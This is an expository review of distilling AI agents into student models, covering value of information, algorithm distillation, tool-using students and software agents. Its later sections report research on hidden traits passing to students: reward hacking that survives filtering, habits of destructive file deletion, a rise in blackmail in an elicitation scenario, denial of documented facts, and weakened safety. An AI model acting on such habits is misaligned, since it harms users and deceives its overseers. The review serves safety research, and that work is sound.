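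The same reasoning applies to any task. Let $x$ be the question, $s$ a fact that the question leaves open, and $U(a,s)$ the value of giving answer $a$ when the fact is $s$. A student that sees only $x$ gives each answer with some probability $P_S(a\mid x)$, so its average score is

$$\sum_a P_S(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a,s)\mid x]\ \le\ \max_a\,\mathbb{E}[U(a,s)\mid x]$$

The left side is an average over answers, so it can't exceed the largest value being averaged. The right side is that largest value, the score of the best fixed guess. No student can beat that guess, however large the student is or however good its teacher was. With more records, the student can learn how common each infection is, and therefore which guess is best, but it can't learn which infection the next patient has.

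An agent can make an observation $o$ before it answers, and choose a different answer for each result. The resulting gain is called the value of information:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[U(a,s)\mid x,o]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[U(a,s)\mid x]\ \ge\ 0$$

$V$ is never negative because the agent can always ignore the result, just as the agent in Gwern's proof can always decline to act. An observation that costs $c$ is worth making when $V>c$. In the example, $V$ is 0.5, ten times the cost of the test.

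The gain shrinks as the fact becomes easier to guess. If 98% of patients with these symptoms have the first infection, a student that can't order tests scores 0.98 by always prescribing the drug for that infection. An agent that tests everyone still scores 0.95, so the student does better.

Some facts are missing only for a particular student. In *Position*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) use the term "knowledge boundary" for the line between tasks a model can do reliably by reasoning alone and those that require outside information. This boundary differs between models, so a large model may give a film director's birthplace without searching, while a small one has to look it up. More training or a larger network can move the boundary, but neither can supply the result of a blood test that nobody has done.

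### Copying an experimenter

A student can still learn from records how to run tests and use the results, but the records have to show the testing. If they contain only symptoms and prescriptions, the student learns to prescribe each drug half the time, like the robot that saw two closed boxes.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a strong example of this, a student that learned through behaviour cloning to run experiments. Each episode had five variables, A to E, and the student had five steps to experiment before pursuing its goal. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E, so the student had to rely on the results of its own experiments rather than the pattern in its training data.

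Simpler rules could have earned some of the student's near-optimal reward. For example, the student might have repeated whichever experiment gave E its highest value, or relied on correlations between the variables. Lampinen and colleagues compared the student's choices with four such rules and found that they matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched any of the rules.

To test whether the student needed to experiment, the researchers removed the experiments from both training and testing. One version of the student had no chance to explore, and another could watch the variables vary naturally but not change them. Both did much worse than the student that could experiment, as the inequality predicts, although the version that could watch did better than the one that couldn't explore at all.

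The expert tested every variable in order, so its experiments were easy to copy. In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which ones. The student learned to test only those five, once each, even when it had not seen that combination of variables in training.

The student needed varied training data. The original records covered 1,277 patterns of links between the variables. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced this to 428, the student performed worse on new links, and with 195 it performed poorly. The systems were also small, with only two settings for each variable, so the results don't show that a student could learn laboratory science in the same way.

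### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, only one of these features counts, and the student earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in that feature. To find out which feature counts, the student can use a magic wand to make an object unique in one feature, for example by making it the only square, and then see whether picking it up brings a reward.

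During training, the student also had to predict short written explanations of each result, such as a statement that shape was the feature that mattered. Students without this extra task copied the same expert but learned the game less easily.

Explanations also helped when the actions in the records were ambiguous. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so it was impossible to tell from the expert's choices which feature mattered. The researchers then tested the students on objects that were each unique in only one way. Students that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and the same happened with colour and texture. The explanations resolved an ambiguity similar to the one about the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' driving example, without the student having to act during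 training.

The researchers also gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. Its prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It had not learned this strategy from an expert's records in training, so it must have relied heavily on its general knowledge of language.

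### Copying the process of learning

The expert in these experiments followed a fixed procedure for finding things out. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained students on records of agents that were still learning. They ran reinforcement learning separately on many related tasks and saved each agent's entire history, from its early failures to its final skill. A transformer then learned to predict every action from the history before it:

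$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $o_t$ is what the agent sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $h_{t-1}$ contains all its earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the history covers many attempts at the same task instead of one.

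In one task, called Dark Room, an agent starts in the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has 20 steps to find a goal it can't see. Records of an expert show only direct walks to the goal, because the expert has already learned where it is. A student that copies these walks can't tell where to go when the goal is somewhere new. A learning history also shows the agent wandering, finding the reward, and taking more direct routes in later attempts. To predict those later moves, the student has to work out the goal's location from the earlier rewards.

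After training, the student improved over repeated attempts at new tasks, although its weights no longer changed. It did so in several environments, including a three-dimensional maze that it saw only as images. It also needed less experience to learn a task than the reinforcement learning algorithm that had produced its records. This is probably because the algorithm started each task from nothing, while the student had already seen many tasks of the same kind.

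Laskin and colleagues compared learning histories with expert records in a game with ten levers that pay out at different rates. The good levers were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training, but even-numbered 95% of the time in one test. The student trained on learning histories adapted to the change, while one trained only on expert records did poorly in both the familiar and the reversed version. A third system, which learned to explore by acting during training, did well in the familiar version but adapted less well to the reversed one.

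An agent's failures can therefore be valuable training data for a student that must learn something new once deployed. A student can learn how to open the next lock from a record of someone trying digits and listening for clicks, but not from a record of the final code. DeepSeek-AI's filter for correct solutions suits students that will answer questions without outside feedback.

The method requires the student's context, the stretch of history it can take in at once, to be long enough to show improvement from one attempt to the next. Laskin and colleagues therefore chose tasks with short attempts. A single attempt at a programming task can fill tens of thousands of tokens, so a history that shows improvement across attempts would be extremely long.

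### Students with and without tools

Language models usually act by calling tools. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compares students that learned to use tools with students that learned only to reason in writing. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The training questions included 1,000 from HotPotQA, which requires combining two facts, and 2,000 from a collection of mathematics problems. The teacher wrote out each solution step by step for the reasoning examples, and could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and run Python code for the tool-use examples. The researchers discarded wrong answers in both cases. The tool-using students learned to predict the teacher's thoughts and actions but not the search results or program outputs, since the tools would supply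 those when the students were used.

The table gives average scores on eight tests, four of factual questions and four of mathematics. The students in the third column received documents from one search with each question but could not search again.

| Student's parameters | Reasoning only | Reasoning with documents supplied | Tools | Tools, with two improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6% | 15.9% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
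| 1.5 billion | 21.2% | 24.6% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| 3 billion | 27.7% | 28.5% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| 7 billion | 33.5% | 32.1% | 39.9% | 42.6% |

The students learned much of their tool use from the records. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 7.9% when prompted to use the tools, mostly because small models often wrote code that would not run.

Students gained more from choosing their own searches than from receiving documents. On HotPotQA, the three-billion-parameter student scored 26.8% with reasoning only, 40.6% with documents supplied and 48.4% with tools. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a student has to find the director's name and then search for that person, so a single search based on the original question may miss the birthplace. On questions that combine three facts, supplied documents did not help the three-billion-parameter student,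 while tools raised its score from 6.4% to 13.0%.

The results in the last column include two improvements. First, the teacher's tool-use examples began with the opening step of an ordinary written solution. Second, the trained student wrote eight possible actions at each step, discarded those whose code failed, and kept the one with the most common result. With both improvements, each student matched or beat a reasoning-only model of the next size up, and the seven-billion-parameter student beat the score its teacher got without tools (39.5%). Part of that advantage came from the extra computation, because the reasoning-only students in the table answered only once. Without the improvements, the smallest student fell short of the reasoning-only model one size up, and the other three roughly matched theirs.

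Kang and colleagues also took a vote over several answers from a reasoning-only student. Voting helped on the standard mathematics problems but made little difference on factual questions, since extra reasoning adds no evidence.

On MATH500, a set of standard mathematics problems, tools helped only the two smallest students. The seven-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% with reasoning only and 67.8% with tools and both improvements, and the three-billion-parameter student also did slightly worse with tools. The teacher's score fell too, from 79.2% in writing to 69.2% with tools. Kang and colleagues suggest that Qwen models had already been trained extensively on written solutions to such problems. Some of the problems also call for algebraic insight, which running code doesn't provide.

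In these tests, tools made up for what small networks could not store or calculate. The strict limit from the medical example does not apply here, because a 2018 copy of Wikipedia doesn't change and a large enough student could in principle memorise it. If the questions had been about today's news, larger networks would not have helped.

### Software and web agents

Fixing software requires many more actions than answering a factual question. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark, has 500 problems from real software projects. For each one, an agent receives the project's code and a report of the problem. It reads and edits files and runs programs, and it succeeds if the project's tests pass.

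In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two large teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt thousands of problems between three and twelve times each. They discarded failed attempts and problems that the teachers always or never solved, which left about 12,600 attempts. After training on these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 57.8% of the test problems, up from fewer than 10%.

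The researchers then let the student learn from its own attempts. The table shows the results alongside those of *SWE-Lego* (2026) and *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), which used only supervised fine-tuning. The projects differ in their teachers, base models and limits on the length of an attempt, so comparing the student before and after reinforcement learning is more reliable than comparing projects.

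| Project and student | After copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Master*, 32 billion parameters | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| *SWE-Master*, 4 billion | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| *SWE-Lego*, 32 billion | 52.6% | – |
| *SWE-Lego*, 8 billion | 42.2% | – |
| *SERA*, 32 billion | 54.2% | – |

For the larger *SWE-Master* student, copying added about 50 percentage points and reinforcement learning added fewer than four. Reinforcement learning still matters because those last few points include problems that the student could not reliably solve by copying. The student also used more steps as training went on, and the gain was larger for the smaller model.

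The reinforcement learning was hard to stabilise. At first, about 20% of attempts reached the limit on steps or text because the student kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting its work. Song and colleagues found that in 24.3% of these attempts, the student had already fixed the problem. They began submitting the work automatically when an attempt reached the limit, and gave half the usual reward if it passed. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs only a reward, with no worked examples, but is harder to stabilise than supervised fine-tuning.

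Copying can also be cheap. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches the performance of SkyRL, an earlier reinforcement learning project, at one twenty-sixth of the cost. It cost about $2,000 to produce the data and train a student that beat earlier fully open models. These figures exclude the teacher's own training, when the exploration took place. Shen and colleagues say that the teacher's performance largely limits the student's, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve where no stronger teacher exists.

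Their method doesn't run any tests to check the examples. A teacher makes some change to a project and writes a description of it, then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The researchers measure how many lines of the original change reappear:

$$r = \frac{|P_2\cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of changed lines in the two attempts. If the original change has ten lines and the second attempt reproduces six, $r$ is 0.6. At the amounts of data they tried, the strictness of this check made almost no difference to the student. As with s1's mathematics traces, the examples seem to teach a way of working even when the result is wrong.

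The individual steps may matter more. *SWE-Lego* warns that successful attempts often include mistakes, which a student may learn to repeat. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) similarly argues that a student trained on unnecessary searches and repeated tool calls learns to search wastefully. But removing every mistake would also remove the examples of recovery that the kart-racing students lacked.

Keeping only successful attempts also loses the hardest problems. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes how to construct examples for problems that the teacher would have failed without extra information. Adding these examples raised the student's success rate by eight points and made each attempt cheaper. Giving the teacher four times as many ordinary attempts instead did not produce the same gain. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher given extra information harmed reasoning students, so the benefit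 probably depends on whether the finished example still shows steps that a student could take without that information.

Compounding error also affects web agents, so *WebChain* (2026) recommends using its collection of human browsing records to give an agent a good start before reinforcement learning.

*WebGym* (2026) shows how similar the two methods can be. An eight-billion-parameter model attempted web tasks, and training used only the successful attempts, increasing the probability of every action in them. The success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. This is reinforcement learning, but the update is the same as behaviour cloning on a filtered set of records. The difference is that the student produced the records itself and kept producing new ones as it improved.

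Some actions in software work can be simulated instead of carried out, because a program's code determines what it will do. Song and colleagues trained a separate model to predict, without running the tests, whether a proposed fix would pass them. It was right more than 70% of the time. When the student made eight attempts and this model chose among them, the success rate rose from 61.4% to 70.8%. Perfect choices would have given 76.2%. A model can predict a test result only if the code and the files it depends on are available. It could not predict the reply of an outside service that changes every day.

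### Agents that stopped using their tool

An agent can also learn to do without a tool. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Mini-o3, a seven-billion-parameter model that can zoom in on parts of a picture before it answers. The 1,200 training questions were about the positions of objects in three-dimensional space, such as which way a person is facing. Over 80 training steps, the share of attempts in which the model zoomed in fell from about 20% to about 2%, while its accuracy on the test questions rose from 54.5% to 59.2%.

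To find out what the early tool use had contributed, the researchers repeated the training under different conditions. In some runs they banned the tool from the start. In one they gave extra reward for correct answers that used it. In others they added a term to the training objective that favoured varied behaviour, which keeps a model from settling on one approach too soon.

| Training condition | Attempts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
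|---|---|---|
| Tool allowed | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Tool allowed, varied behaviour favoured | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Tool banned, varied behaviour favoured | 0% | 57.8% |

In ordinary training, banning the tool lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, which is weak evidence that early use helped. The runs that favoured varied behaviour provide stronger evidence, with accuracy reaching 62.9% when the tool was available and 57.8% when it wasn't, although both models almost always answered without zooming by the end. The tool's main benefit therefore seems to have come during training.

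With the bonus, the model zoomed in about three times as often as in ordinary training, but this was not enough, because it kept looking at much the same parts of each picture. Favouring varied behaviour made it look at more parts. In one example, the ordinary model concentrated on a man's upper body, while the one trained for variety also examined the pushchair he might have been facing. When Kim and colleagues favoured variety only for the first 60 training steps, accuracy still reached 62.5%.

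These results complicate the argument by Wang, Qian and colleagues that agents should use tools only when they can't manage without them. They argue that an agent that relies on tools for tasks within its ability will not get better at doing those tasks alone. Kim and colleagues' model could answer most of the questions without zooming, but varied use of the zoom tool early in training still appears to have made it better at answering without the tool.

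This was reinforcement learning on a single model, with no separate teacher and student. Even so, the system needed to act during training but hardly at all in use, probably because zooming adds little when the whole picture already shows enough to answer. Kim and colleagues saw a similar decline in tool use on medical images with a wider range of tools. They point out that other visual tests, in which the object may be tiny, practically require zooming. A model that stopped zooming on those tests would have to guess at details it could not see.

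## Whether goals and bad habits come with the skill

Kim and colleagues' model almost stopped using its zoom tool but seems to have kept what it learned from using it. A student might likewise pick up an agent's goals or bad habits without ever getting the agent's tools. The student's answers could then reflect those goals, and it could act on them once someone connected it to a computer.

### Making a tool from an agent

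In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind that pursues goals. He distinguishes how developers produce a system from what it does. In his model, AI systems provide services. The Alignment Forum's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results on a task, using bounded resources and time. A system that translates a contract fits this definition, but one that increases a company's profits indefinitely does not. The model allows for agents, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler treats them as one class of product rather than as necessary for progress.

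A distilled student seems to fit Drexler's model well, since exploration happens during its development and the finished student only performs a task. However, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. His report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Most students today start from a foundation model, so they have many abilities and tendencies that their task doesn't require.

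In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It could, for example, help researchers design more capable AI without relying on agents. Bengio and colleagues don't assume such a system would stay free of agency by itself, so they suggest safeguards. One is to fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world, so that the system can't improve its score by changing the world. Another is to ask only counterfactual questions. A published prediction that a bank will fail may cause the panic that makes it fail, but this can't happen when the system is asked whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the prediction.

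A student trained on a fixed set of records meets the first condition, but an agent produced those records. One reply is that predicting an agent well can amount to behaving like one. If a model could perfectly predict a grandmaster's moves, anyone who played its predictions would win as often as the grandmaster. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to predict the teacher, and knowing the teacher's goals helps it do so.

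The reply doesn't show that the student adopts the goal, since a historian can predict a general's decisions without wanting the general to win. The comparison is imperfect because predicting is all that the student does. Whether a particular student has acquired a goal therefore depends on how it behaves in situations that the records don't cover.

### Imitation, goals and the ability to act

Suppose a teacher agent keeps a server's disk from filling up by deleting old log files. A student trained on the teacher's records might copy the deletions, acquire the goal of keeping the disk clear, or do both. What the student learns is a separate question from whether it can delete files.

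To test for imitation, researchers can give the student new cases that resemble the recorded ones and check whether it chooses the same actions as the teacher.

A test of whether the student has learned the goal has to make the copied actions useless. The researchers might remove the delete command, or fill the disk with videos instead of logs. A student that only imitates would still try to delete logs, or give up, while one that pursues the goal would compress the videos or move them elsewhere. It would be more worrying if the student looked for a way around an explicit instruction to leave the files alone.

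Whether the student can act depends on how people deploy it. They can test this by checking which of its outputs take effect without a person's decision. A student with no tools can only recommend deleting the logs, but an administrator who follows every recommendation gives it much the same influence as tools would.

Lampinen and colleagues' student passed a small test of goal pursuit by using its own experiments to raise a variable when the pattern in its training data pointed to the wrong action. The researchers wanted it to have this goal. Most experiments on unwanted traits use a weaker test, checking whether a preference or habit appears outside the kind of data that transmitted it.

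### Traits in unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is surprising evidence of this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model with the instruction "You love owls" in its prompt continued sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to choose owls. The effect also occurred with code and reasoning traces. It occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

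A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its liking for owls is $a$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ to 1, which also changes its number output from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to output 1 on number prompts. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5, so the student's liking for owls rises to 0.5.

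In a different model, the number output might still be $a+b$ while the liking for owls is $a-b$. Training this model on the same numbers also raises both weights to 0.5, but the liking for owls stays at 0.

The general argument works the same way. Let the student start from weights $\theta_0$ and let the teacher have weights $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. If the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the training prompts change with the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

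$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If $\Delta$ was a small training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will not decrease its own preference for them and will usually increase it. If the teacher and student start from different weights, the difference in their outputs is no longer $J\Delta$ and the guarantee no longer holds.

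This argument applies to a teacher that acquired its trait through training. In the main experiment, though, the teacher's weights never changed, because only its prompt differed. Blank and colleagues found that the prompt works much like a constant shift in the model's internal activations $h$, which they estimate as

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

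Adding $v$ to the activations of a model without the prompt, a technique called steering, produces a similar preference. Blank and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers taught the student a shift in nearly the same direction as $v$. When they removed $v$ from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. Of the 16 animals they tested, steering could not make the model prefer four, and preferences for those four did not transfer to the student either.

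Their account also explains why the effect rarely transfers between different models. The same shift changes what a model writes about animals and, in ways specific to that model, which numbers it writes. Steering OLMo, another open model, towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait. Training OLMo on Qwen's numbers would therefore not push it towards the shift.

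### How robust the effect is

Later replications disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Much of the dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights $W_0$ and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

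Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) attribute the first of these results to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate for every rank. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 different sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples.

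Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the update, or fitting it to more examples, favours simple changes to the model. Learning to like cats may be a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than memorising them. If this explanation is right, a developer can't prevent transfer by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model.

The transferred trait can still depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, a short text that introduces the model as Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that a prompted teacher passed on simple preferences in only one of four models and did not pass on a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. They developed a stronger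 method that trains a steering vector for the teacher.

The signal is also hard to find and remove, because it isn't contained in any one small part of the teacher's internal state. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students matched only a random selection of that state's dimensions. They picked up the teacher's preference almost fully with 500 dimensions, and it largely disappeared only when they matched a single dimension.

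### Habits that survive filtering

Developers are more likely to distil useful work than random numbers, and they are likely to filter it for bad behaviour, but the filter may miss the part from which the student learns the habit. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout studied reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their programming tasks included an incorrect test, so a program could pass every test only by handling that case separately.

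Researchers prompted a model to favour hacks, kept only the solutions that did not hack, and trained the model on these without the prompt. All 146 training examples had honest final answers, but the model still became more likely to hack on new tasks, including ones of the same kind.

The reasoning traces offer a likely explanation. In an analysis added to *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, half the traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The filter removed dishonest answers but left reasoning that could easily lead to them. Many distillation projects keep every trace with a correct answer, so their filters have the same weakness.

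In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for a similar effect in agents. They trained a teacher, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as writing reports, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool. They trained a copy of the original model on the remaining plans and tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or take a milder step such as archiving it.

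They also trained two control students. One student's teacher had learned random harmless tasks. The other's had learned the same 150 tasks as the biased teacher, in the same format, but with reversible actions instead of deletion. In another test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated environment.

| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, when able to investigate | Attempts that destroyed something |
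|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls matter because some of the apparent transfer was only a change in style. All the teachers wrote short plans that immediately committed to one action, and students that copied this style sometimes committed to a destructive action. Once the agents could investigate, the control students chose destructive actions first almost as rarely as the original model did, but the biased teacher's student still did so about a quarter of the time.

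The size of the effect is uncertain. In three training runs of the main experiment, the students' first choices were destructive 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. The filter removed so many plans that the set of surviving tasks may have carried information about the teacher. That can't fully explain the effect, because students with 14 and 32 billion parameters also acquired the habit even though the filter kept most of their data. An AI auditor that checked 1,200 filtered plans removed only one, and the transfer did not fall.

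Dang and colleagues' students acquired a default behavior more than a goal. When the task forbade destruction, they complied at least 97% of the time in nearly every condition. A student with the goal of deleting things would presumably have looked for a way around the ban.

### Traits that cross between model families

Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans. It chose destructive actions first 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three runs ended far below the original model's rate. This is weak evidence that the habit passed from one model family to another.

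Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found stronger evidence with other traits. One teacher, a Qwen model, denied documented facts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government about 44% of the time. Conmy trained a small Llama model on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general questions, after removing the four answers that a classifier linked to China. The Llama student denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training, even though nearly all its training data appeared to have nothing to do with China.

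In another experiment, the teacher was a Gemma model that almost always resorted to blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it. Training on its answers to general questions raised the blackmail rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron from about 5% to 26%, but a smaller Qwen student hardly ever resorted to blackmail. Removing the 844 questions that involved role play made no difference. Replacing Gemma's answers to those questions with another model's reduced the rate to 8.7%.

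These results don't contradict the account of subliminal learning, because the answers were ordinary text and may have contained subtle clues to the trait. Conmy notes follow-up work suggesting that answers about politics in general may have taught the Llama student to lie about China. Feng and colleagues report that, in another dataset, people and AI judges could often identify a teacher's supposedly hidden preference by reading its answers. A student without the teacher's quirks can learn from such clues but learns little from random numbers.

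### What a fresh student leaves behind

A student may not learn an ability at all if its teacher has it but never shows it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning is training meant to remove an ability, but existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then suppressed its ability to predict Korean. One of their methods made its predictions on Korean text close to random. They then trained a second model, the student, to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. The student had the same design but started from random weights, and it learned English but not Korean. When they trained both models on Korean text, the suppressed model relearned it quickly, while the student took much longer,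 in some cases about as long as a model that had never seen any Korean. The results were similar when they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

The student's starting weights mattered a great deal. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had never seen Korean. One student started as the original bilingual model and another started with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, but the formerly bilingual student then learned Korean much faster than the other. Its weights still contained much of what it needed to recover the ability, even though its outputs no longer showed it.

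Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They changed its weights to

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta$ is the suppressed model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to replace. More damage made the ability harder to recover but the repair more costly. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining without the unwanted data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It worked less well on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, which became more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge but lost almost five points on a general knowledge test. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired it with too little data.

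The experiments on unlearning and on transferred traits are compatible. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the teacher models no longer showed the unwanted ability in their outputs, and the most robust students didn't share the teacher's weights. Conmy's teacher models still had their traits when they generated the training answers, so even an unrelated student could learn from hints of those traits in the answers.

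### Safety in distilled reasoning models

Distillation can also lose good habits. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 32 open models from 13 families gave harmful responses. The students that DeepSeek-AI trained on R1's solutions were consistently less safe than the models they were based on, and were among the three least safe families.

The test counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning trace or the answer was harmful, which gives reasoning models more chances to fail. But the three safest models also wrote reasoning traces, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the result. The students may have learned less cautious behaviour from R1's solutions, or fine-tuning mostly on mathematics and code may have weakened habits from earlier safety training. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar loss when its assistant became much worse at following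 instructions after training on company documents. Li, Zhen and colleagues' comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Copying a safer teacher does not reliably make a student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe and reasoned worse after being fine-tuned on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though only 3.1% of attempts to get around o1-mini's own safety training succeeded. One possible reason is that a refusal shows the student the teacher's conclusion but not how the teacher reached it.

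Training for safety can also reduce a model's skill. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training one of the R1 students on data from Qwen3-8B improved its safety score by 25.3% but made it worse at reasoning. Training a model on safe responses it had written itself preserved its reasoning.

But a student does not have to copy everything its teacher does. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the researchers steered the teacher towards refusing, so it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. They trained students on it with a localised form of on-policy distillation, and the students became safer without becoming reluctant to answer harmless questions.

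### Goals that nobody has tested for

None of these experiments includes a full version of the disk test, in which the copied actions stop working and the student has to find another way to reach the teacher's goal. Conmy's blackmail experiment comes closest, since his general questions did not teach the student that scenario. But the scenario itself gave the model a goal, so the student became more willing to use blackmail without acquiring a new goal.

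The teachers also differ from an agent that has spent millions of attempts pursuing reward. Most got their traits from a prompt, a steering vector or a short round of fine-tuning. Conmy's teachers already had their traits, but he doesn't trace those traits to exploration. A goal developed during long reinforcement learning might be harder to pass on than a liking for cats because it is more complex, or easier because it affects everything the agent writes.

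Little of this work uses on-policy distillation, which laboratories now use to merge specialist models. The studies also don't test whether a student without tools would slant its advice to serve a teacher's goal. Dang and colleagues' first test is a partial exception, because the student only wrote plans, and a person following them would have deleted more files.

### Choosing the data and the base model

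Removing bad examples is still worthwhile, but the remaining data may not be safe. Conmy reduced unwanted behaviour more by replacing answers than by deleting them. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers lowered his student's rate of denial to about 5%. This requires knowing which questions to add, and the link between role play and blackmail wasn't obvious beforehand.

Developers therefore also need to test the finished student, especially on tasks where the instructions leave room for a bad choice. Dang and colleagues recommend testing the teacher in the same way. One test run is not enough, because their three students differed so much even though the teachers were similar. Feng and colleagues' results also show that the same data can be nearly harmless under one training method and harmful under another.

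Using a student from a different model family blocks most subliminal transfer of traits, but the student can still pick them up from clues in ordinary text. It can also make on-policy distillation less effective, because that method works best when teacher and student reason in similar ways. A specialist that started as a copy of the student is a convenient teacher for this reason, but the similarity also makes hidden traits easier to pass on. Starting the student from random weights protects best against inheriting what a teacher has suppressed, but the student then has to learn language from scratch, which gives up much of the saving that made distillation attractive.
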